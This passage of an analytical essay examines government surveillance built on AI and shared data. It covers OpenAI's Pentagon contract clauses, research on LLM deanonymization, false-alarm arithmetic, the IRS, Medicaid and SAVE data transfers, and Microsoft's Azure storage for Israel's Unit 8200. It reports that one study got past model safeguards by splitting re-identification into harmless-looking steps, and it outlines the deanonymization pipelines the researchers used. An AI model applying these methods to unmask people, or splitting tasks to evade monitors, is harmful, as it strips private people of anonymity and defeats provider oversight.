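Fortune (2026) reported that many AI researchers and policy experts had criticized the deal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went back to the Pentagon, and on March 2 the company published two additional clauses. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the changes but not formally signed them.

Under the first new clause, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon says it understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with bought personal data. OpenAI also said that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement before they could use its services.

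This is an improvement because an officer who used the model to track a particular American through purchased phone locations would now break the contract, even if no law forbade it. That matters for buyers such as Special Operations Command, which OpenAI's exclusion of the NSA would not cover because it is not an intelligence agency.

The published clauses may still allow several kinds of analysis. EFF, a digital rights group, objects to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", because the government has long described its collection of Americans' messages as incidental. Tech Policy Press raises the same concern about Americans who turn up in large datasets. Other phrases are just as loose. FISA's definition of a "U.S. person" includes citizens and permanent residents but not, for example, a student on a visa. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following someone over time, so a lawyer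 could argue that they do not cover a single search for phones that were at a certain mosque last Friday. The clauses also do not define "identifiable information", and a list of phone locations may contain device numbers instead of names.

A court might reject all these readings, but the uncertainty weakens OpenAI's position. The company says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it, but it would risk paying damages if a court then found that the government had complied. OpenAI also says the contract preserves today's surveillance standards even if the law or Pentagon policy changes. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a commentary on the deal, calls this doubtful, based on the published text.

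The exclusion of the NSA is also hard to verify, because OpenAI described it without publishing the clause. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the exclusion was in the contract. Poulson found that OpenAI already had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, when it announced the exclusion. One officer has led both Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time, so OpenAI's work for Cyber Command may be difficult to separate from the NSA.

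### What the contract records show, and Google's terms

In September The Intercept published more than 400 pages of contract records that it obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes agreements under which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI would refine their models for work that included intelligence analysis. An OpenAI amendment dated February 27 places company engineers inside military units, including combat commands. OpenAI presents its staff's involvement as a safeguard. An engineer on the spot might notice misuse, but that engineer's job is to make the system work for the unit.

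The government completely blacked out a section of OpenAI's February amendment called "System Oversight". The records released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks, so the comparison is incomplete. The amendment predates the new surveillance clauses by three days, so it cannot show what the Pentagon signed in March. OpenAI told the reporters that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance.

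Another document describes models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security customers. If OpenAI had agreed to that, the contract's ban on surveillance would have had less technical support, because the model would seldom refuse requests. OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The equivalent passage in the February 27 amendment is blacked out. The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a more compliant model, but not that OpenAI promised one.

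Google's terms seem to give the supplier less control. The Next Web reports that Google confirmed a deal allowing use on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", a day after more than 580 employees had urged the company to refuse. According to a report by The Information, which Reuters relayed but could not verify, Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

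| | OpenAI, February 28 | OpenAI, March 2 | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | Unchanged | Any lawful government purpose |
| Domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring", consistent with existing law | No intentional surveillance of US persons and nationals | The system "should not be used for" mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
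| Bought data | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking with it | Not mentioned in the reported passages |
| Safety filters | OpenAI controls them | Unchanged | Google helps change them on request |

"Should not" is usually weaker than "shall not" in a contract. Google's sentence also covers autonomous weapons, and its closing words about human oversight may apply to both the weapons and mass surveillance. If so, the sentence would allow mass surveillance that a person supervises.

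### What language models add

Intelligence agencies combined large datasets long before language models existed. Just Security describes older systems that mainly linked records through a shared identifier, such as a name or phone number. Analysts had to sort the material into categories first. A language model can extract facts from unsorted text, such as a complaint, a forum post or an interview transcript, and compare them with other documents that share no identifier.

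A model can also infer facts about a writer that the text does not state. By 2023 Staab and colleagues had shown that language models could work out a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary posts. Du and colleagues later built a system of four cooperating AI agents to do this automatically, and reported in 2025 that it extracted personal attributes with 85–92% accuracy. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested two widely used models on posts from Reddit and Debate.org, a debating site. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers combined each model's guesses across many posts by the same person and gave more weight to the confident ones. Posts that each reveal little can therefore reveal a person's political position when analysed together.

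Inferring personal attributes from someone's writing takes little preparation. *GraphProfiler* (2026) includes a prompt of about a page for inferring one attribute, such as income level or birthplace, from a few of a user's texts. The prompt allows the model to use indirect clues but not to guess from stereotypes, and it requires a confidence score and a short reason. An analyst could write a similar prompt in a few minutes to judge whether a user is likely to attend a protest.

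The best recent measurements concern re-identification, which means working out who a person is from data that don't include their name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on cases where they already knew the answer. They took accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, whose owners had linked them to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. They also split individual Reddit users' histories into two profiles and tried to match them.

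For the large tests, the researchers used a model to summarise each person's posts, then converted the summaries into lists of numbers so that a computer could quickly find similar profiles. A model then compared the closest candidates in detail, and the system ranked or scored its answers by confidence so that the researchers could discard doubtful ones. In a separate test, they gave an AI agent a description of the person and let it search the web.

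In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used interviews that Anthropic had released with some details removed, in which 125 scientists described their use of AI. Li picked out the 24 that discussed published work and had an agent search for each publication. Lermen and colleagues later tried 33 interviews from the same collection.

| Test | People sought | Found | Share of answers correct |
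|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News profile to real person, agent with web search | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| LinkedIn page to one of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Reddit users across film communities | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |
| Reddit users before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | About a third | 99% |
| Redacted interviews, Li | 24 | 25% | 6 of 7 |
| Redacted interviews, Lermen and colleagues | 33 | 27% | 82%, by the researchers' own judgement |

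In the LinkedIn test, an older statistical method identified 0.1% of people at the same standard of accuracy. The search for similar profiles identified 4.4% on its own, so the model's detailed comparison accounted for most of the improvement. People who had written more were also easier to match. When the researchers allowed one answer in ten to be wrong, they could match 3% of Reddit users who had mentioned one film in both communities and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

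These success rates probably overstate how often people who try to stay anonymous would be identified. Someone who puts a LinkedIn address on a forum profile is not hiding, and may have left many other clues. Li's matches also didn't always identify the scientist, because some were to papers with several authors rather than to a thesis with one. On the other hand, neither team had the phone locations and browsing histories that an agency can buy. An agency hardly needs a language model to identify people from location data, since earlier research found that four points in time and place were enough to single out 95% of people in a mobile phone dataset. The model mainly helps by connecting such data with what people write.

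Li got past the models' safeguards by dividing the work into harmless steps. Lermen and colleagues doubt that suppliers can detect re-identification, because it consists of ordinary summarising, searching and ranking. This weakens OpenAI's claim that its automated monitors can independently verify that the Pentagon respects the ban on surveillance. A request to summarise the movements of one numbered device looks much the same whether the device belongs to a foreign spy or a teacher in Ohio. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) examines whether an agent may also identify people as a by-product of an innocent analysis.

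### The price of reading everyone, and the false alarms

Suppose an agency wants a model to read 10,000 tokens about each of 330 million people. A token is a short piece of text, and 10,000 of them make about 7,500 English words. The total is 3.3 trillion tokens. List prices vary by model and supplier, so the cost is easiest to see with two assumed prices:

- At $1 per million tokens, the reading costs $3.3 million.
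- At $5 per million tokens, it costs $16.5 million.

Writing a short profile of each person would add to the cost, as would buying and storing the data. But even the higher figure is less than a tenth of the $200 million ceiling on OpenAI's original Pentagon agreement. A person reading 250 words a minute would need half an hour for each file, or more than 80,000 years of full-time work for the whole population. The need for staff limited earlier surveillance programmes even when the law did not. During the Vietnam war, according to Just Security, an Army programme that spied on protesters and civil rights groups used some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans.

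Investigating a person costs much more than reading a file. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each profile their agent tried to identify, and Li paid less than 50 cents. At $1 to $4 each, investigating everyone would cost $330 million to $1.3 billion. An agency would save most of that by having the model read everyone's file and investigating only the people it flagged.

That plan fails badly if the people it seeks are rare. Let *p* be the share of the population who are true targets, *d* the share of targets that the model detects, and *f* the share of innocent people it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are right is then

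*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 10,000 people in a population of 330 million were planning violence, a model that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would find 9,000 plotters. It would also flag about 330,000 innocent people, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be right. For half of them to be right, the model could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 37,000.

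A second check helps, but perhaps less than it seems. If it keeps 90% of the real plotters and clears 90% of the innocent people flagged, 8,100 plotters and some 33,000 innocent people remain flagged, so only one flag in five is right. A second model that reads the same misleading post may repeat the first model's mistake. Just Security says that analysts tend to trust a system's output, and may fear blame for ignoring a correct flag more than for acting on a false one. An innocent person could end up on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge.

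The same arithmetic casts doubt on one result from Lermen and colleagues. They estimate that, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match in the database, their method could find 9% of the matches with 90% of its answers correct. That would require no more than about one false match per million accounts without a true match. They tested 5,000 such accounts, so the estimate must depend on having seen no false matches among them at the strictest setting. But a method that wrongly matches one such account in 5,000 would have more than a one-in-three chance of producing no false matches in that test, and fewer than 5% of its answers would be correct if only one account in 10,000 had a match. The researchers warn that their estimates vary widely when matches are this rare.

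False alarms are less of an obstacle to political surveillance, because many political opinions are widely held. If half the population holds a view, and a crude model detects 90% of those people and wrongly flags 10% of the others, nine out of ten people it flags will hold the view. Governments usually justify mass analysis as a way to find a few dangerous people, but it is much better at sorting citizens by their beliefs. A government that wanted to intimidate its opponents might not care about the remaining errors.

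### The security case and its safeguards

The false-alarm problem largely disappears when investigators start with a lead. Suppose 10,000 accounts have been in contact with a known foreign intelligence officer and 100 of them belong to his agents. The same model would flag 90 of the agents' accounts and about 10 belonging to innocent people. Used this way, the model could connect pseudonymous accounts, read intercepted messages in many languages and spot a network before it does harm. Despite his doubts about OpenAI's contract, Carson pointed out that excluding the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would keep the company's models out of urgent work on the war with Iran.

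Defenders of such analysis can also point out that the data are already for sale. A rule that stops only the US government from buying them still lets foreign governments and private companies buy them. In its July 2026 principles for national security work, OpenAI argues that democracies should not go without powerful AI while authoritarian states use it, and that elected governments should decide on intrusions into privacy under the law. This is a good argument for letting agencies analyse some purchased data, but it does not show that they should search everyone's data without a warrant or a prior lead.

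The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, says that law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. But the government does not count its purchases of data as surveillance, so the bar does not cover this disputed practice. The foreign-intelligence requirement also depends on officials' restraint. Just Security, whose analysis is openly critical of the administration, warns that designating foreign groups as terrorists gives agencies a reason to investigate Americans with even a distant connection to them.

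The 2024 framework lists more practical controls, including limiting access, requiring written justification for searches and deleting Americans' details. These would reduce casual misuse if agencies adopted them. But deleting names protects privacy less than it used to, because a model can now recognise a person from the rest of the text.

OpenAI's July principles go further than its contract by covering everyone within a government's jurisdiction, including the student on a visa. But they reject "unauthorized or unconstrained" analysis, so a government could still authorise a very broad programme with a few limits. They also reject inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using those traits against them. This would seem to allow a list of citizens' religions that officials had not yet used against anyone, although the people on it would already have lost their privacy.

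The company also accepts that it may have a limited view of sensitive work, and wants government overseers to have audit logs and AI tools for checking them. This is the most promising of the safeguards, because a model that can read millions of citizens' files at low cost can also review every search an analyst makes. It could flag searches that name no foreign target or that select people by religion or opinion. The log would need to record each search and the reason given for it, and someone outside the agency would need the power to read the log and stop the programme. The published parts of OpenAI's contract do not show whether anyone has that power.

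## Joining civilian government databases in the United States

Civilian agencies get most of their data about Americans directly from them, because people cannot file taxes, enrol in public health insurance or get a Social Security number without providing it. In 2025 the Trump administration began opening these records to agencies that had not collected them. The main recipients were the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of DHS that arrests and deports people.

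Most of this work was ordinary database matching, the older method of linking records through a shared name, number or date of birth.

### The order to open the files

The policy began with the White House's *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on March 20, 2025. An information silo is a database that only its own agency can use. The order's stated aims were to reduce duplicated work and detect fraud and overpayments. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), agency heads must give federal officials "full and prompt access" to unclassified records and let agencies share and combine them. They must also obtain access to data from every state programme that receives federal money, even if an outside party holds it.

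An executive order binds officials but cannot repeal a law, so the administration still needed legal authority for each transfer. (A bill introduced that December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6749* (2025), would write the order itself into law.) Three transfers ended up in court:

| Records | Authority the government claimed | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers' addresses, from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to ICE | An exception in the tax code for criminal investigations | Searched for the last known address of each person ICE asked about |
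| Details of people enrolled in Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, from health officials to ICE | A July 2025 agreement and laws on sharing basic identity data | Gave ICE access to the records; a separate tool mapped addresses |
| Social Security records and state voter rolls, joined through a DHS system | Immigration laws from 1986 and 1996 | Compared each voter with a Social Security record, field by field |

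None of these steps requires a language model.

### Purpose limitation and its exceptions

Proposals in the 1960s called for a government data centre that would merge different agencies' files on each person, probably under the person's Social Security number. The public objected, and in 1974 Congress passed the Privacy Act to prevent such a system. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts this history in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a ruling on the voter checks.

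The Privacy Act of 1974 contains a version of purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for another. A federal agency may not disclose a person's record, even to another agency, without that person's written consent. But it needs no consent for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose for which it collected the record. The agency must publish a notice of any new routine use and invite comments at least 30 days beforehand.

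In practice, the agency that wants to share the data writes the notice that permits it. The remaining protection depends on how "compatible" is interpreted. Courts have looked for a "meaningful degree of convergence" between the old purpose and the new one. Guidance from the White House budget office in 1987 is much looser and would allow any use the executive considers "necessary and proper", which could include almost anything a government may lawfully do.

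The act also allows disclosure for law enforcement if the head of an agency asks in writing and specifies the records and the activity that requires them. Texas relied on this exception to defend the voter checks, although nobody had shown that any official made such a request.

The Privacy Act itself also gives people few ways to stop a disclosure. To block a whole programme, they have to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law that lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions. The government argued in the voter case that they could not use that law in this way. Sooknanan disagreed, but if a higher court sided with the government, a programme could break the Privacy Act and keep running.

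### Tax addresses

Tax records have stronger protection. After Watergate, Congress barred the IRS from sharing taxpayer information with other agencies unless they met strict conditions. One exception covers criminal investigations unrelated to tax, and the administration used it to help ICE find people to deport.

In summer 2025 ICE asked the IRS for the last known addresses of 1.28 million people it suspected of being in the country unlawfully. The IRS provided 47,289 addresses before a judge stopped it. The law required ICE to supply an address for each person it asked about, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. Mundo Now's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026) adds that the IRS processed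 requests marked "unknown address", and that ICE named the same contact person for all 1.28 million. Checking the requests at one minute each would have taken that person more than ten years of full-time work.

The failure happened because the software used a very simple rule and no one reviewed individual requests. A more advanced system might have rejected the false addresses, but it could not have supplied a valid reason for each request.

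Two panels of the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached different results. In February 2026, the first refused to halt the agreement between the IRS and ICE, as FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE* reports. It read the tax code as allowing the IRS to disclose addresses for criminal investigations in response to a valid request. On September 8, the second panel upheld an order blocking the procedure the IRS had actually used, finding that it did not ensure valid requests. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the first was about what the law permits when a request is valid.

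According to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*, the second panel also warned that unlawful disclosures would probably be difficult or impossible to remedy. The IRS can still share addresses lawfully, but it must notify the trial court first. In a separate case in February, a judge in Massachusetts barred ICE from using IRS data in enforcement.

### Medicaid records and Palantir

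In July 2025 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) gave DHS daily access to the personal data of all 77 million Medicaid enrollees, including their home addresses and Social Security numbers. CMS did not announce the agreement, and 22 states sued after an Associated Press report revealed the sharing.

Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco first blocked the transfers, then allowed some in a December ruling. The Independent's *After judge's ruling, HHS authorized to resume sharing some Medicaid data* reports that ICE could receive basic identity and contact details about immigrants living in the country illegally. For the 22 states, Chhabria barred the sharing of sensitive medical information and all data about citizens and legal immigrants. Vollers notes in *ICE is using Medicaid data to find out where immigrants live* that these limits did not apply to the other 28 states.

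The order assumes that CMS can separate these groups, which may be hard. Both undocumented immigrants and some immigrants with legal status can receive emergency Medicaid. KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* points out that the dataset available to researchers does not distinguish between the two, and that a person's status may have changed since the data were collected. If CMS's own files have the same gaps, filtering software will fail to remove the records of some people the order protects.

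On January 7, 2026, CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. Joffe-Block (2026), in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, describes what happened next:

- ICE passed the January 7 data to Palantir, the company behind the military's Maven system.
- In July CMS sent ICE the same file again by mistake, while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit.
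- ICE deleted the new copy, then discovered that half a dozen users still had the January one. An ICE official told the court that it was technically difficult to promise that ICE had found every version.

The states asked how officials knew that Palantir had purged the data. Officials replied that ICE had sent it in a Microsoft Teams chat and that someone had deleted it from the chat. Deleting it there would not remove any copy a Palantir employee had already saved. Palantir has since told NPR that it purged the dataset (*ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*), but its word is weaker evidence than an independent check of its systems.

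Palantir also operates ELITE, an app that shows ICE agents the addresses of people they may deport. According to Fortune (2026), 404 Media reported that ELITE draws on Medicaid data, maps potential targets and gives each address a "confidence score" for how likely it is to be current. A simple program could calculate such a score from the age of each record and the number of databases that agree. Neither the map nor the score needs a language model, though Palantir may use one elsewhere in the tool.

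ELITE lets ICE plan arrests using addresses from health records, which clinics need for sending letters about appointments. Patients are aware of this risk. Vollers cites a court filing from a Chicago clinic about a woman who delayed her first prenatal visit until her third trimester because she feared that enrolling in Medicaid would expose her husband to deportation. She had developed complications that earlier visits could have addressed.

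Chhabria warned the government in April that it would lose access to the data if it could not handle them carefully. *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026) reports that the government then agreed to temporarily stop using the 22 states' data. Chhabria himself paused the sharing in late May, but by September the two sides still disagreed about whom his order covered. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he told them to agree on its scope. He was unsure how it should treat people in the Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals programme, which protects some immigrants who arrived as children.

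### Checking the citizenship of voters

DHS runs a system called Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), which is about 40 years old. Officials used it to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits, one person at a time. They normally needed an identification number that DHS had issued, so SAVE contained few records of people born in the United States.

A second executive order in March 2025 told DHS to help states check the citizenship of voters. On May 22 DHS launched a SAVE that could search Social Security records and process a whole list of people at once. DHS later connected it to passport records too. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a check of a voter roll works like this:

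1. A state official fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number, and uploads it.
2. SAVE sends the data to the Social Security Administration, which looks for each person in its master file.
3. The file returns a true-or-false answer for each matching field, a citizenship code and any record of death. If the state supplied only the last four digits of a Social Security number, DHS also receives the full number.
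4. If the code suggests that a voter is not a citizen, SAVE searches other federal records, provided it has a DHS identification number for that person. Staff review what it finds.
5. Without such a number, SAVE asks the state for more information. The state probably does not have it, so it has to ask the voter to prove citizenship.

The main error was predictable, because someone who gets a Social Security number as an immigrant and later becomes a citizen does not have to tell the Social Security Administration until they need a new card or claim a benefit. The old citizenship code can therefore stay on file for decades. This does little harm at the agency, because it collected the code to decide who could work and receive benefits. In documents from July and September 2025, DHS itself warned of these inaccuracies and described the new SAVE as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act.

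Texas ran more than 18 million voters through SAVE and flagged 2,724. One of them was Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became a citizen as a teenager. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) reports that he received a letter giving him 30 days to prove his citizenship. The court record includes four naturalised citizens whom Texas challenged this way. Two sent proof and kept their registrations, but Nel and another voter lost theirs.

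By April 2026 states had checked more than 60 million voter records and SAVE had flagged 21,000 people as potential noncitizens, according to a DHS spokesman quoted in NPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (2026). That is about one record in 2,900, but a low rate of flags does not show that the flags are right. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in Travis County, Texas, a quarter of the flagged voters had already proved their citizenship. The true share of errors there could be higher, since other flagged voters may be citizens who never had to prove it. One county is too little evidence for a national estimate, and no official count has settled the number of errors, but if a quarter were typical, SAVE would have wrongly flagged more than 5,000 citizens nationwide.

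Judge Sooknanan ruled on June 22 that the new version of SAVE violated both the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act. She found that Social Security data had nothing to do with checking voters, so using it for that purpose was not a compatible use. The agencies had also published their notices more than five months after the system went live. She ordered them to stop using the system.

The Supreme Court suspended her order on September 25, weeks before the midterm elections. Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that the majority was concerned that election officials would be unable to investigate individual voters. Federal law allows such investigations in the 90 days before an election, although it forbids states to remove voters systematically during that period. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing for the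 three dissenters, objected that the majority had not considered the harm to eligible voters. SAVE can operate while the case continues, but the Supreme Court has not finally decided whether it is lawful.

### The government's case

Some data sharing clearly makes sense. If one agency keeps paying a pension because it cannot see a death record in another agency's files, comparing the two sets of records saves public money. Sharing data also spares people from giving the same information twice. Law enforcement is another legitimate purpose. Noncitizens may not vote in federal elections, and Chhabria found that some sharing of Medicaid data with ICE was "clearly authorized by law".

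Claims about savings need a stricter test, in which an audit counts the payments that each match stopped or recovered and subtracts the cost of the work and the harm from stopping legitimate payments. The figures released in these three disputes count items such as addresses sent to ICE and flagged voters, who may be eligible, so they don't show whether the matches saved money. Louisiana flagged 390 of its 2.9 million registered voters and found that 79 of them had voted at least once over several decades. Its secretary of state conceded that errors could account for some of the flags, according to Biometric Update's *Rapid expansion of DHS’s citizenship database raises new election concerns*. These unaudited results give little support to the idea of widespread illegal voting.

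POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, argues that the March order was more about deportation than efficiency. Each of the three transfers either fits that view or concerns elections. But these are the transfers that provoked lawsuits. A programme that stopped payments to dead people would attract less attention, so the three are poor evidence of how the order has been used overall.

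Those who argue for joining records also have to explain why narrower methods would not work. Since 1988 federal agencies have been able to match records under a written agreement that meets conditions set by Congress. In 1996 Congress created a pilot programme for checking whether job applicants are allowed to work. The Social Security Administration could confirm or reject the details an employer supplied but could not release anything else from its files, and the government could not use the programme's records for another purpose. A check of voters' citizenship could follow the same design. It would still need better citizenship data, but DHS would not have to receive full Social Security numbers to get an answer.

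In its *Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2026), the State of Texas defended bulk searching as a "software-customer-service improvement". It does improve the service for an official with a long list. But it also lets the state check everyone and look for reasons afterwards, whereas an official who can search for only one person at a time needs a reason to choose that person.

### The office that can search everything

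When agencies keep separate records, an official who wants another agency's data has to persuade someone there with a different boss and a different job. That person may know things the requester does not, such as why a citizenship code is out of date, and may refuse. The acting head of the IRS resigned over the agency's agreement with ICE. Once the systems are connected, officials can search the data without the other agency's help, so a resignation there no longer delays them.

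DHS gained the most from these changes. States upload their voter rolls to check voters' citizenship, but DHS may share the uploaded records within the department for immigration enforcement, law enforcement and intelligence, according to its October 2025 privacy assessment. A state that wants to clean up its voter roll therefore gives DHS new information about its residents. It then has to rely on DHS's answers, which it often cannot check.

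A small office close to the president can also gain influence across many agencies. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump set up to cut costs, helped make bulk searches in SAVE possible and seems to have been involved in the agreement to share tax data. In August 2026 a court ordered DOGE to disclose its internal communications about that agreement, according to The New Republic's *Judge Rules Trump’s Defense of IRS-ICE Agreement Is “Weak Sauce”*.

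Language models could extend this power to material that ordinary matching cannot use, such as caseworkers' notes and letters to an agency. But agencies can already sort people into lists using shared identification numbers. On March 31, 2026, Trump ordered DHS to use SAVE and other federal data to compile lists of eligible citizens in each state. Opponents have challenged the order in court. If states adopted such lists, a voter missing from one might have to prove to a local official that a federal database was wrong.

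## Microsoft, Israeli military intelligence and the International Criminal Court

Intelligence agencies and courts also keep sensitive records on computers they don't own. In August 2025 journalists reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Seven weeks later Microsoft disabled some of the services it provided to the military, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Earlier that year Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, lost his email account after the US government imposed sanctions on him. In his case the pressure came from the government of the country where Microsoft is based, not from the company's terms.

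### What Unit 8200 stored and how officers used it

The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, investigated the unit together. Their reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and obtained internal Microsoft documents.

Israel controls the Palestinian telephone networks, so it has long been able to intercept calls, but storage limited how many it could keep. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the military intelligence unit's own servers could hold the calls of only tens of thousands of people it had marked as suspects. In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and in 2022 the unit began using a separate, specially secured area of Azure. It could then record the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank.

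The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* reports that the unit usually kept calls for about a month, and longer when it wanted to, so officers no longer had to choose their targets in advance. An officer who became interested in a shopkeeper, for example, could listen to calls the shopkeeper had made three weeks earlier.

By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, enough for about 200 million hours of audio. The hours are calculated from the storage size, and some of the data may belong to other units. As a rough check, the unit's slogan of a million calls an hour would mean 720 million calls a month if it collected them day and night. If those calls averaged three minutes, they would fill 36 million hours, less than a fifth of the total. So either the unit kept many calls for much longer than a month, or much of the data was something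 else. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* gives a lower figure for the surveillance data, up to 8,000 terabytes.

Less is known about the role of AI. A system called "noisy message" scans text messages between Palestinians in the West Bank and gives each a risk rating based on whether it contains suspicious words. The unit developed it before the Azure project, and a fairly simple program could do this. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) describes a more important use, in which the military transcribed and translated calls on Azure and checked the results against its own AI targeting systems. A computer can search the transcripts of a month of calls for a name in seconds, while no staff could listen to them all.

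Three sources from the unit told the reporters that the archive had helped prepare airstrikes. One said officers would examine the calls of people near the target before a strike in a crowded area. Others said the archive had prevented attacks on Israelis, although it did not prevent the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. One officer said that when the military wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, the archive was "where they find the excuse".

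Microsoft and the Israeli military dispute much of this:

| Question | Reporters' evidence | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Did Nadella support the plan? | A Microsoft record has him suggesting a gradual move of up to 70% of the unit's data | Microsoft says he attended for ten minutes and nobody discussed what the data contained |
| Did Microsoft know about the calls? | Documents suggest that its engineers expected raw intelligence, including audio files | Microsoft says it did not know, and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity |
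| Did the archive help plan airstrikes? | Three sources from the unit | Microsoft had said in May that it found no evidence of its technology harming people in Gaza |
| Did Microsoft store the military's data at all? | Leaked files on the data held in the Netherlands and Ireland | The military says Microsoft has not worked with it on storing or processing data |

The military's denial is the weakest of these replies, because Microsoft later found evidence that Israel's defence ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands. The evidence about Nadella is more ambiguous. A record from the time is better evidence than a later recollection, but Sariel seems to have spoken only of "sensitive workloads", and Nadella could have supported moving a great deal of secret data without knowing that it included a population's phone calls. The claim about airstrikes rests on anonymous officers, and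 nothing Microsoft has examined could confirm or refute it.

### What Microsoft could check without opening the files

Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military after earlier press reports. In May 2025, it announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, reviewed documents and found no breach of its terms (Microsoft, 2025). It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. The phone calls, however, were reportedly stored on Microsoft's own servers.

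The Guardian published its findings on August 6. On August 15 Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The investigators read financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the customer's files. Records like these can show that a ministry account is using a lot of storage in the Netherlands and paying for AI services, but not whether a given file holds an intercepted call or a training video.

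Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees on September 25 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence supported elements of the Guardian's report. He said the company had disabled certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, such as cybersecurity. In May 2026, EFF and four other groups asked Microsoft to release its full findings, which it has not published.

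Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Those commitments are reasonable, because a bank or hospital would not use a cloud company that opened its files whenever a newspaper made an allegation. Anthropic also says it cannot see what the Pentagon does with Claude.

But privacy explains only part of what Microsoft missed, because some of its own staff may have known. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior people at the company worried that employees of its Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open with headquarters. Several of the employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. An employee with an Israeli security clearance may also be unable to tell an American manager what a secret project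 is for. The May review found nothing, perhaps because the people who knew the answer couldn't or wouldn't give it in interviews.

The measures Microsoft announced in June 2026 are mostly aimed at this problem. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* promises stricter reviews before the company signs national security contracts, a closer look at how it manages foreign security clearances, and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. None of this requires Microsoft to read customers' files. The measures may still not be enough, since an employee who supports a project has no reason to report it.

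### The move to another cloud

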